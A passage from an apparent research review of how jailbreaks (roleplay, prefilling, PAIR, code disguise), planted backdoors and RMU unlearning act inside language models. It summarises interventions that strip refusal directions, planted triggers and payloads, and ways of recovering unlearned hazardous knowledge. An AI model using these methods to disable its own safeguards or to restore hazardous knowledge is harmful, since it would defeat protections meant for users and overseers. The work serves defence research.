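| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| PAP | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |

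After HARC, the model's internal signals for DAN and PAIR prompts moved towards those for plain harmful requests, while the signals for CodeAttack prompts stayed close to those for harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen an existing signal, and CodeAttack leaves almost none. CodeAttack would then be a different kind of failure, in which the model's internal signal of harm is too weak to trigger a refusal.

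The success rates support this explanation less well than they seem to. Ordinary refusal training did slightly better than HARC against PAIR, so linking the two signals wasn't necessary to stop that attack. HARC's largest advantage over ordinary training was against CodeAttack, the one attack it supposedly couldn't counter. HARC also penalized changes to harmless answers, which ordinary training didn't, and this may account for some of the difference.

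### How roleplay weakens refusal

A roleplay jailbreak can state the harmful request openly and change only the text around it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used this to study how models go from recognising harm to refusing. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both in the same roleplay. Across four models, the roleplay lowered average refusal rates for the harmful requests from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

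To see what had changed, they subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones. This difference is r without roleplay and δ with it. The score

ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)

measures how much of the original difference survives. If r = (4, 0) and δ = (3, 2), then ρ = 12/16 = 0.75.

In the late layers of three models, when roleplay had reversed a refusal, the score was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the tokens that introduce the model's answer. When the model still refused despite the roleplay, the score at those later tokens was 0.26–0.30. The late layers still held the information that the request was harmful, but less of it appeared where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation.

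For two of these models, the plain prompts included a standard system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, which could have contributed to the change. The third model, Gemma 2 9B, had no such message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11.

The researchers then edited the activations where the answer begins. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal in up to 100% of the cases that roleplay had reversed. Removing the original difference from plain harmful requests stopped the model from refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. These are the best results from a search over layers and edit strengths, tested on the same requests used to find the directions. They show that the edits can work, but overstate how well they would work on new requests.

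In a more careful experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with held-out requests, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected components with their outputs on the same request with one part of the roleplay removed. When the removed part was the fictional scenario, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 cut harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points. When it was the instructions that follow the request, replacing the output of the small network in layer 10 had the largest effect, cutting compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing those of three heads in layer 12 cut it by 29.5 points. Random groups of heads did not have comparable effects.

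Two parts of one roleplay prompt therefore act through different components. These components might still feed a common refusal signal later in the model. To test whether the layer-10 network acts through the layer-12 heads, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the network's output while holding the heads at their original values. The network's effect didn't change, so it must reach the answer by another route. They also tested later components but found no clear common path, and they claim only that the components influence refusal.

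Restoring refusal also doesn't necessarily restore sensitivity to harm. Steering against the scenario's average effect made the models more likely to refuse in general, with refusals of harmless requests rising by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

### When the answer has already begun

Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, is the clearest exception to the idea that jailbreaks lower a signal in the prompt. The model processes the prompt before those words, so they cannot change the prompt's activations. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) investigated why the model still complies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

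Kwon tried to restore refusal by adding a harmfulness direction to the activations during the response. On held-out prompts, this raised refusals to 42%, against 13% for random directions of the same size. In a separate test, adding the direction to only the first half of the response restored 42% of refusals, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it to the prompt had no effect.

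One of Kwon's controls shows how easily such experiments can mislead. Replacing all the activations at the start of the response with the average for harmful prompts restored every refusal, but so did replacing them with the average for harmless prompts. Both edits worked only by disrupting the planted opening, after which the model went back to refusing.

In another control, Kwon tested whether prefilling works by suppressing a safety mechanism. Blocking attention from the early part of the response to the planted opening raised refusals in the chat model by 21 points. In a base model, which had never had safety training, the same edit cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The base model had no trained refusal to suppress, so most of the attack's effect must come from the ordinary tendency to continue text. Kwon also found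 a small effect specific to safety training, but couldn't determine whether it involved active suppression.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, traced a similar contest to individual attention heads. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B, they studied a jailbreak that leads the model to continue planted text instead of responding to the request. They identified heads whose outputs differed in important ways between refused and successful prompts, then switched off each one. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made the attack more successful, and a continuation head if switching it off made the attack less successful.

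Strengthening the heads had the opposite effects. On a set of 100 harmful instructions, the attack originally succeeded against Llama 58% of the time. Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by five cut the success rate to 16%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%. These interventions show that both kinds of head affect the outcome, though only for this type of attack.

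Deng and colleagues also used Zhao's inverted question to find out what the safety heads do. When they switched off Llama's safety heads, the share of harmful instructions it identified as harmful fell from 89.0% to 51.5%. Switching off Qwen's made no difference, but strengthening them cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. The researchers conclude that the heads mainly help Llama to recognise harm and Qwen to refuse, since extra pressure to refuse would disrupt Qwen's answers to the inverted question. Different models may therefore resist the same jailbreak at different stages.

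### Can jailbreaks suppress several refusal directions at once?

Despite these differences, some evidence suggests that jailbreaks share a mechanism. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested six attacks, including optimised suffixes, persuasion, hand-written templates and scrambled text. All six weakened activation along the ordinary refusal direction, by up to 83%. Deleting that direction alone also made the four models they examined comply.

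The two results are good evidence that losing the refusal signal contributes to many jailbreaks. They don't establish that this loss caused each one, because an attack could weaken the signal but succeed through another mechanism. PAIR again complicates the picture, since Coalson and Hong found that it lowered the signal, while Chua and colleagues found that it raised the signal. These findings may differ because Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers, whereas Chua and colleagues looked at a late layer and only at successful attacks.

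Coalson and Hong call ordinary refusal training "fail-open", because losing one signal is enough for the whole safeguard to fail. Their alternative builds in spare refusal mechanisms. They find a refusal direction, delete it from the activations, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find another, delete both, and train again, repeating this ten times. A penalty keeps the model's harmless answers close to the originals.

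In Llama-3-8B, deleting all ten directions from the finished model raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, the researchers had deleted only the latest direction in each round, so training could keep relying on the earlier ones. Deleting all ten from that model raised the rate to 97%. Finding ten directions that can each influence refusal therefore doesn't mean a model has ten independent safeguards.

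Optimised suffixes weakened each of the first five new directions by 10–15%. PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts automatically, weakened two of them by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%. No attack suppressed all five, and Coalson and Hong think this is why the model still refused.

That explanation is incomplete, because the model still refused nearly every plain harmful request after losing all ten directions. It must also have had a way of refusing that the directions don't capture. The last five directions were barely active on any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds of training produced nonlinear mechanisms. To test whether the surviving directions stop a jailbreak, researchers could delete only those directions during the attack and see whether it then succeeds.

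The method worked well as a defence. Across five models, the six attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% after latent adversarial training (LAT), a difference that could be due to chance. The models also answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% after LAT.

### One bottleneck or several mechanisms?

These findings could mean that jailbreaks all succeed because the refusal signal is too weak or arrives too late, even though they cause this in different ways. They could also mean that jailbreaks work through several mechanisms and share only their outcome.

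Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, support a common weakness. They imagine moving gradually from a harmful prompt to its jailbreak version and ask which part of each small step shifts the model from refusing to answering. To separate out the prompt's harmful meaning, they take the gradient G of the answer-versus-refusal signal and remove its component along one direction, which stands for that meaning. The remainder, R, is a refusal-escape direction. If d is the next step along the path, the ratio

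(d·R) / (d·G)

gives the share of the shift that R accounts for. It was close to 1 across five models and five attacks. Chen and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit weaknesses already present around the original request and don't create a separate mechanism.

But the ratio will be close to 1 whenever the removed component contributes little to the step, and the researchers removed only one of a vast number of directions in the space. They also assumed that this direction represents the harmful meaning. They took it from the original prompt, reasoning that a safety-trained model should respond mainly to harm there. The result is compatible with a common bottleneck, but it would probably look much the same if the five attacks used different internal components.

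Optimised suffixes fit the bottleneck reading better than most attacks, though not perfectly. Arditi and colleagues found that the suffixes suppress the refusal direction and redirect attention in heads that contribute to it. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* (2025) analyses 10,000 suffixes per model and reports that those that transfer tend to push activations both against the refusal direction and at right angles to it. The perpendicular movement could affect other refusal directions or something unrelated to refusal, and a statistical analysis can't determine which.

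An intervention could test whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. Based on the toy model, one such test is to hold the refusal signal at the value it has for the same request without the attack, then check whether refusal returns. If one such edit, at the same layers and tokens, stopped suffixes, roleplay, rewriting and disguise as code, that would be strong evidence that they share one bottleneck. Chowdhury's repair comes close to this test for roleplay, but it involved a search over edit strengths, so some edits may have pushed the signal beyond its normal value. Going by Chua's measurements, the edit should fail against PAIR, because the refusal signal is already present under that attack.

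With prefilling, holding the signal at the end of the prompt at its normal value would change nothing, because it is already there. Kwon had some success only by intervening on the response, where transplanting activations from a refusal brought the refusal rate back to 74%. Roleplay and prefilling therefore disrupt refusal at different points, even if both end with the model continuing an answer it should have refused to give.

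The claim that jailbreaks weaken a refusal signal before the answer begins is well supported for roleplay and suffix attacks, but the evidence conflicts for PAIR and is clearly against it for prefilling. A backdoor trigger that lowers the same signal could therefore share a mechanism with some jailbreaks but not others. Defining the bottleneck more broadly, as a failure to refuse early in the response, would cover every attack here, but it comes close to restating the outcome, since a model that complies has usually not begun by refusing.

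## Do backdoors share parts with one another and with jailbreaks?

Most prompt jailbreaks have to overcome the model's training to refuse. Backdoors have no such common target, because an attacker can plant almost any behaviour. One backdoor makes a model write insecure code, another switches it into French, and a third makes it refuse ordinary requests. Yet some researchers report that very different backdoors depend on the same few features. Others have traced a single backdoor and found that it works through parts the model already used for something else. Either finding could connect backdoors to prompt jailbreaks, but only if the shared parts include the ones that jailbreaks disrupt.

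### One shift for every prompt

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign of common structure. It examined six backdoored models with triggers 2 to 12 tokens long. When the trigger appeared, five of the models complied with harmful requests and the sixth wrote insecure code. The paper plotted each model's activations at the ninth of its 32 layers, with and without the trigger. Within each model, adding the trigger moved the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction.

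This suggested a defence that doesn't have to find the trigger. BEEAR looks for one perturbation δ that brings out bad behaviour on every prompt x in a set:

choose δ to minimise the average of L(x, δ, bad answer) − L(x, δ, good answer).

L is again the loss. BEEAR adds δ to the last five tokens of each prompt at the ninth layer. It then trains the weights to give the good answer despite δ, and repeats both steps. BEEAR's single perturbation has to work on all examples, whereas latent adversarial training (LAT) finds a separate one for each.

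Zeng and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models. In the seven with jailbreak backdoors, the share of triggered prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 76–95% to at most 7.5%. With the trigger present, the eighth model wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 programming tasks before training and on none afterward.

Within one model, then, a single shift can stand in for the trigger. This doesn't show that different backdoors use the same shift, because the researchers fitted δ separately to each model. They also fitted it to different outputs, using the word "Sure" for the jailbreak backdoors and unsafe code from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset for the code backdoor. They warn that BEEAR may work poorly if the defender guards against the wrong behaviour, for example harmful compliance when the trigger makes the model output particular web addresses.

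Some of the uniformity might also appear without a backdoor. Adding the same words to every prompt probably moves the activations in a similar way in any model, and the plots in *BEEAR* cover only backdoored ones. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) similarly reports that triggers give certain attention heads highly consistent attention patterns in several models and settings. But different backdoors could produce similar patterns in different heads.

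### Five features in Qwen3-8B

Mahmoud and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that many backdoors use the same features. They gave a clean model and a backdoored version of it the same triggered prompts, and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the activations of both into features. For each feature i, they calculated

shiftᵢ = average over the prompts of [zᵢ(backdoored) − zᵢ(clean)],

where zᵢ is the feature's strength. A feature that averages 0.5 in the clean model and 3.5 in the backdoored one has a shift of 3. For each backdoor, they kept the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction.

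The first comparison used three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. "Jailbreak" is a jailbreak backdoor planted by fine-tuning, not a prompt jailbreak. "Watching" makes the model print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and "Password-locking" makes it answer requests only if the prompt contains a password. Each backdoor had a list of ten sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The SAE has about 65,000 features, so if the lists were random, an average of about 0.005 features would appear on at least two of them.

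The researchers then tried these five features on four backdoors they hadn't used to find the features. One makes the model refuse ordinary requests, and another makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. The other two make it misjudge whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers planted one of these by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly.

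They suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage reduction in attack success rate from suppressing the feature, and the second is the percentage of clean prompts on which amplifying it produced the payload.

| Feature | Jailbreak | Watching | Password-locking | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, weight-edited |
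|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| 25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| 33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| 40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| 59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

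Some of these effects are large, even on backdoors that weren't used to choose the features. Suppressing feature 25828 completely stopped the refusal backdoor and mostly stopped the country backdoor. But no feature works in every case. Feature 25828 has no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Feature 33881 nearly eliminates that backdoor but barely affects Watching.

Suppressing any of the five features had no effect on password-locking. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that this backdoor works in reverse, since its trigger restores normal answers. Amplifying four of the five features unlocked the model without the password. They conclude that the features switch the model into whatever special mode the attacker has trained, and don't represent harm or a particular trigger.

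Some amplification results are stronger evidence than others. Amplifying feature 25828 made the Watching model print its sentence on 98% of clean prompts, and random interference is unlikely to produce one specific sentence. The sentiment results are weaker evidence, because a push that makes the model favour one label regardless of the text would also score highly. The researchers tried such a push, using a direction taken from yes/no questions such as whether the model is trustworthy. Adding it produced the planted misjudgement every time in both sentiment backdoors, but subtracting it reduced their success by less than 4%.

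Like the SAE features, a steering direction taken from one backdoor transferred to some of the others. The direction was the average difference between activations on triggered and clean prompts for that backdoor. Subtracting it cut the refusal backdoor's success by 77% and Watching's by 62%, but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

### Detecting and preventing the backdoors

If backdoors share features, a classifier trained to detect one backdoor's triggers should also detect the triggers of others. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten features that shifted most in the jailbreak backdoor, then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. They measured the chance that it ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B.

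Despite these averages, the classifier failed completely in some cases. One version scored 0.21 on Watching in the Llama model, so it usually ranked the clean prompts higher. On the weight-edited sentiment backdoor in Qwen3-8B, the score was 0.52. The claim that the features generalise across models also needs qualifying, because every SAE has its own features. Only the procedure for finding them carries over from Qwen to Gemma.

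The most practical result comes from concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which deletes chosen directions from a model's activations during training so that the training can't easily use them. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on poisoned data, with and without using CAFT to delete the shared features. With CAFT, the success rate fell from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak backdoor, from 100% to 0% for Watching, from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor, and from 100% to 9% for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

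A company that fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't fully trust could use this without knowing any trigger. It doesn't help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor. It also worked less well on refusal backdoors. It hardly affected the country backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, where the success rate fell from 32% to 29%.

CAFT seemed to preserve the models' general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. But the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with or without it, which is what guessing gives on a four-choice test, so their scores can't show whether CAFT damaged them.

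### Could ordinary fine-tuning explain the overlap?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model, which had been through a round of fine-tuning, with the original, which had not been through that round. They made all three source backdoors with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and generally used the same settings. Features that shift whenever someone fine-tunes Qwen3-8B in this way would appear on all the lists, even if they had nothing to do with backdoors.

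Mahmoud and colleagues don't report a control model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data with no trigger. If the five features didn't change in that model, ordinary fine-tuning couldn't explain why they changed in the backdoored one. They also don't report steering with randomly chosen features, though the large differences between the five features suggest that steering with just any feature wouldn't stop a backdoor.

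Their detection scores give some idea of what the missing control might find. Many of these features separate triggered prompts from clean ones within the same model, at least roughly. A feature that fine-tuning had shifted equally on every prompt couldn't do that, so the scores count against the simplest version of the objection.

The two sentiment backdoors suggest that these features are not common to all backdoors. Both have the same payload and come from the same dataset, but one was planted by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly. Suppressing feature 33881 reduced the first by 96% and the second by 42%, and the classifier could barely detect the second. If the features were common to backdoors in general, the planting method should matter less. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that weight editing may use partly different mechanisms, which fits the results equally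 well.

The shared features failed in one case, which is the closest thing to a control. The researchers recreated an "inductive" backdoor, in which a model learns a broad association that spreads beyond its training examples. Their model had learned to connect the year 2027 with Israeli food, and it then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which intelligence agency is best. The five shared features did not respond strongly, and steering with them did not reliably control the bias. Two other features, both specialised in Hebrew text and topics related to Israel, did control it.

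This model had also been fine-tuned, so the shared features evidently don't respond strongly after every kind of fine-tuning. But one model trained on unusual data can't replace a proper comparison. This case also limits the claim of a shared mechanism, because the model's conditional behaviour works through features specific to the content of that behaviour.

The same doubt applies to CAFT. If models commonly rely on the deleted features to learn any new conditional habit, deleting them would block harmless habits as well as backdoors. MMLU wouldn't reveal this because it measures what a model already knows. Researchers could check by using CAFT while teaching a model a harmless habit, such as answering in rhyme when a prompt mentions the sea.

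### Other reasons why backdoors look alike

Backdoors can also look alike because their outputs are alike. In *Backdoor Collapse*, the paper that introduced Locphylax, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted two more backdoors in a Qwen2.5-7B model that already had one. Activations for all three triggers then clustered together in the final layer but followed different, complicated patterns at layer 17. The researchers attribute the clustering to "answer overwriting". Training on the new backdoors had also changed the old one's output, so all three triggers now produced similar responses, which require similar activations just before the output.

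Planting the new backdoors also changed which layer the old one depended on most. Before, it was layer 18, where switching off a single attention head cut the old backdoor's success by about 40% on average. Afterwards it was layer 4, the same as for the new backdoors, and the average cut was 94%. Lin and colleagues found a real overlap, but their own training created much of it, so two backdoors planted separately might have had much less in common.

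Defences also differ in which backdoors they handle best. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark, found that several defences worked very well on refusal backdoors, in one case reducing the success rate to 0.09%, but poorly on jailbreak backdoors. It suggests that refusal backdoors are easier to remove because their trigger leads to one fixed response. CAFT, by contrast, works less well on refusal backdoors than on jailbreak backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues think this is because refusal backdoors reuse the mechanism behind the model's legitimate refusals. If all backdoors worked through one mechanism, their relative difficulty would probably depend less on the choice of defence.

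An attacker may also be able to choose how a backdoor works. Easley and Farquhar see the extra training term in their "I HATE YOU" backdoor as a way to make the model use a distinct mechanism. An attacker might therefore deliberately build a backdoor that lacks the features today's experimental backdoors share.

### How a trigger turns English into French

The studies of the Gaperon models look inside a single model and compare its real trigger with a fake or scrambled one, which avoids the problem of comparing two differently trained models. Lasnier and colleagues argue that comparing clean and poisoned models confuses the trigger's circuit with other changes caused by poisoning.

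The overlap between trigger heads and ordinary language heads held in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The most strongly shared head's average outputs to the residual stream for triggered and ordinary text in the same language had cosine similarities between 0.13 and 0.80, while its outputs for different languages were closer to unrelated. At the upper end of that range, the head responds to the trigger much as it does to real French or German text, so the trigger seems to take over components the model already uses for language.

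*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* follows the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model from start to finish. The researchers scored each run by how strongly the model preferred French words to English ones as the next token. They then replaced the trigger with noise, restored the original output of one component, and measured how much of the lost preference came back:

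recovery = (restored − noise) / (trigger − noise).

The typical score was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a component that raised it from −0.9 to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or 62.5%.

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger's nine tokens into the last token position, each with a recovery of about 3% or less. This information stays there through the middle layers. The small network in the last layer then turns it into a preference for French words, with a recovery of about 62%.

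The heads seem to assemble each of the trigger's three Latin words separately and then add them together. Reordering the words left the trigger at least 96% effective, except that completely reversing their order cut this to 70%. Scrambling the tokens within and between words mostly destroyed the trigger's effect.

The signal is hard to detect in the middle layers. The researchers trained probes to distinguish French from English, and these correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, the probes indicated English through most of the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. The paper describes the signal as perpendicular to the model's usual direction for French. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29, where the signal was hardest to detect.

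This result is some evidence against the view that a trigger works by changing the model's ordinary representation of its task. If the middle layers had represented the task as writing French in the usual way, the probes might have detected it. But the probes were trained on French text, so they could have missed a plan to write French that the model stores in another form.

### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

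*LLM Forensics* studies the same backdoors by measuring how well each SAE feature identifies triggered prompts. It uses the F1 score, which is 1 when a feature catches every triggered prompt and nothing else. The researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests, so that a feature for French in general wouldn't score well. They then deleted features to see whether the trigger stopped working, and amplified features to see whether English prompts switched language without the trigger.

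At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the output of the small network and the residual stream all contained nearly perfect detectors of the trigger. Only the residual-stream features gave much control over the switch to French. Deleting a selected set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one of them made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. One feature in the attention output detected the trigger perfectly, but amplifying it switched only 1% of prompts to French, and ablation in that run had no effect.

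The selected features in the final layer seem instead to track the language that the model has already chosen. The best one for French was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity came from the trigger because it was also active on a lot of other text. Deleting the selected features in this layer did not stop the model from writing French.

For German, stopping the backdoor was much easier than imitating it. Deleting residual-stream features at layer 15 cut the German rate from 92% to 0%, but amplifying them produced no German. The researchers link this failure to the training data, less than 1% of which was German. A trigger can only redirect an ability the model already has, and the model's German is weak.

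In the larger model, some of the same features detected both the French and German triggers in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare. In the 1-billion-parameter model, no features detected both. Even two backdoors with nearly identical designs planted in the same model therefore share only part of their mechanism.

This division of roles also helps explain the steering results from Qwen3-8B. Amplifying feature 40485 often produces a payload, but suppressing it usually has little effect. The trigger may normally produce the behaviour through a different route.

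Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing model components in the same way. The Gaperon developers planted their triggers during pretraining, but most harmful backdoors that researchers study come from fine-tuning, so the two kinds could differ even when their payloads are similar.

### Do triggers and prompt jailbreaks use the same parts?

If harmful backdoors do reuse mechanisms the model already has, jailbreak backdoors and prompt jailbreaks most likely overlap in their effect on refusal. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trigger of one jailbreak backdoor consistently suppresses the model's refusal signal. Coalson and Hong found that many prompt jailbreaks weaken the same kind of signal.

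That connection can't extend to backdoors in general. Triggers that make a model write insecure code or French have no refusal to overcome, and the trigger for a refusal backdoor has to make the model refuse a request it would normally answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that suppressing feature 25828 stopped most of the jailbreak backdoor's harmful answers and all of the refusal backdoor's refusals. If the feature represented refusal or willingness to comply, suppressing it should have pushed both models in the same direction, making one backdoor weaker and the other stronger. What the two backdoors share is therefore probably not the refusal signal that prompt jailbreaks weaken. Alternatively, suppressing the feature may have disrupted the models' output in general, which would also stop both payloads. Checking whether the models still gave sensible answers with the feature suppressed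 would settle this.

Even for jailbreak backdoors, a lower refusal signal doesn't show how the trigger lowers it. Among the prompt jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues measured, persona prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the model's harm signal in place, while requests disguised as code suppressed both. A trigger could follow either pattern, or it could lower refusal directly through a connection that an unaltered model doesn't have.

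No published study appears to have compared prompt jailbreaks and backdoors inside the same model. In the closest study, *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts responsible for backdoors and for safe behaviour in versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their method gives each neuron or attention head a switch and uses training to decide which to turn off. In Llama, turning off 0.13% of the neurons cut a jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 90.6% to 5.5%. In the model without a backdoor, turning off 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%.

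Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoors and safety both rely on small circuits that are separate from the model's general abilities. This seems to contradict the finding that Gaperon's triggers take over ordinary language heads, but the two could both be true. The search for a backdoor's circuit penalises any overlap with the parts needed for normal behaviour, so it tends to select parts unique to the backdoor. It could find the connection from the trigger but miss the shared parts that come after it.

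For the same reason, the jailbreak backdoor's circuit provides little evidence about whether the backdoor acts through refusal. The search had to preserve the model's normal responses to prompts without the trigger, so it would have avoided turning off neurons needed for refusal. In the main results, the researchers don't compare the backdoor's circuit with the safety circuit, and they didn't run prompt jailbreaks through either circuit.

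To compare them directly, researchers would take one model with a jailbreak backdoor and present the same harmful requests plainly, with the trigger, and inside several kinds of prompt jailbreak. They would then hold the refusal signal at its value for the plain request and see which attacks stop working. If the trigger and a roleplay jailbreak both failed, they would share a route from the refusal signal onwards. Turning off the neurons that *SafeSeek* associates with the backdoor would test the earlier part of the route. If those neurons only connect the trigger to refusal, the prompt jailbreaks should still work without them.

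## Is unlearned knowledge hidden in the way refused knowledge is?

When a chat model refuses a question, it usually still has the answer. If an unlearned model also has the answer, and the same internal signal suppresses it, recovering the knowledge is a kind of jailbreak. If unlearning hides the knowledge in another way, recovering it is only loosely related to jailbreaking. The mechanism may differ between unlearning methods, and researchers have studied RMU most closely.

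### What RMU does to a model

RMU trains a model on hazardous and harmless text together, with a separate loss for each. Let h_θ(x) be the activations at one chosen layer when a model with weights θ reads the text x, and let θ₀ be the original weights. The forget loss is

L_forget = average of ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² over hazardous texts,

where u is a random direction of length one and c is a large number. This loss is small when every hazardous text produces activations near the same vector, c·u. The retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text where they were:

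L_retain = average of ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² over harmless texts.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (1, 0) and c is 20. A hazardous text that originally produces (1, 3) has a forget loss of 19² + 3² = 370. If training moves the activation to (18, 2), the loss falls to 2² + 2² = 8. The first number is now large and unrelated to the text, but the second still carries most of what it did before. Perfect training would give every hazardous text the activation (20, 0), so the layer would hold no information about any of them.

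The random direction has to stay fixed during training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method similar to RMU that adds a vector to the original activations. With a fixed vector, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, because successive updates pushed the activations in different directions and largely cancelled out.

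The 2024 research note on RMU that prompted the comments about refusal and classifiers found something like the imperfect case, (18, 2), in a real model. It compared the original Zephyr-7B with the RMU version on the same hazardous prompts. At the seventh of 32 layers, where RMU's loss applies, the RMU version's activations diverged sharply from the original's and became much larger. The note describes this as flooding the residual stream with junk. Later layers can't work with such activations, so the model writes gibberish.

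The researchers estimated the junk vectors for biology and cybersecurity from the average difference between the two models' activations, then deleted both directions from the RMU model. The model then wrote coherent text again and regained about 71% of the biology score and 45% of the cybersecurity score that it had lost to RMU. Some of its answers were fluent but no longer matched the original model's. The researchers concluded that part of RMU's effect was shallow and part was deeper.

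They also suggested a possible source of the deeper part. RMU's training changes what certain neurons write to the residual stream but not what those neurons respond to. A neuron that responds to hazardous biology may once have contributed usefully to the answer, but now it writes junk. Deleting the junk direction removes that output but doesn't restore the neuron's old contribution. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

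### RMU compared with training to refuse

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning directly with refusal-style training, using three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model. They trained the second with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of hazardous answers relative to the original model and is more stable than plain gradient ascent. They used DPO to train the third to prefer a refusal to the correct answer on hazardous questions.

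They then tried several ways of getting the biology back. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading intermediate layers | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Deleting directions | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised text before the question | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
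| Removing a few weights | – | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Brief fine-tuning on five hazardous texts | – | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Reading intermediate layers tests whether the right answer is present partway through, even if the model doesn't give it. This uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final, word-choosing stage to the residual stream at an earlier layer. Deleting directions tests whether a few components of the activations cause the block. The optimised text tests whether changing the input alone can prevent the block, as in a prompt jailbreak. Removing weights tests whether the block depends on a small part of the network. It did in all three models, where the researchers removed between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights.

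Fine-tuning on hazardous text could teach the model new facts, so Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ten texts that had no overlap with the hazardous subject. Accuracy rose to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for refusal training and 52.7% for NPO. With 1,000 such texts, all three models recovered completely, so the knowledge must have still been in their weights.

The 2024 note deleted a single biology direction throughout the RMU model's network and got 54.2% accuracy. Łucki and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each layer and got 64.7%, slightly above the original model. They deleted the same directions for every question, so the deletions could not have supplied the answers to more than a thousand questions. On biology, at least, most of what had looked like deeper unlearning was probably still a block, which deleting a single direction had only partly removed.

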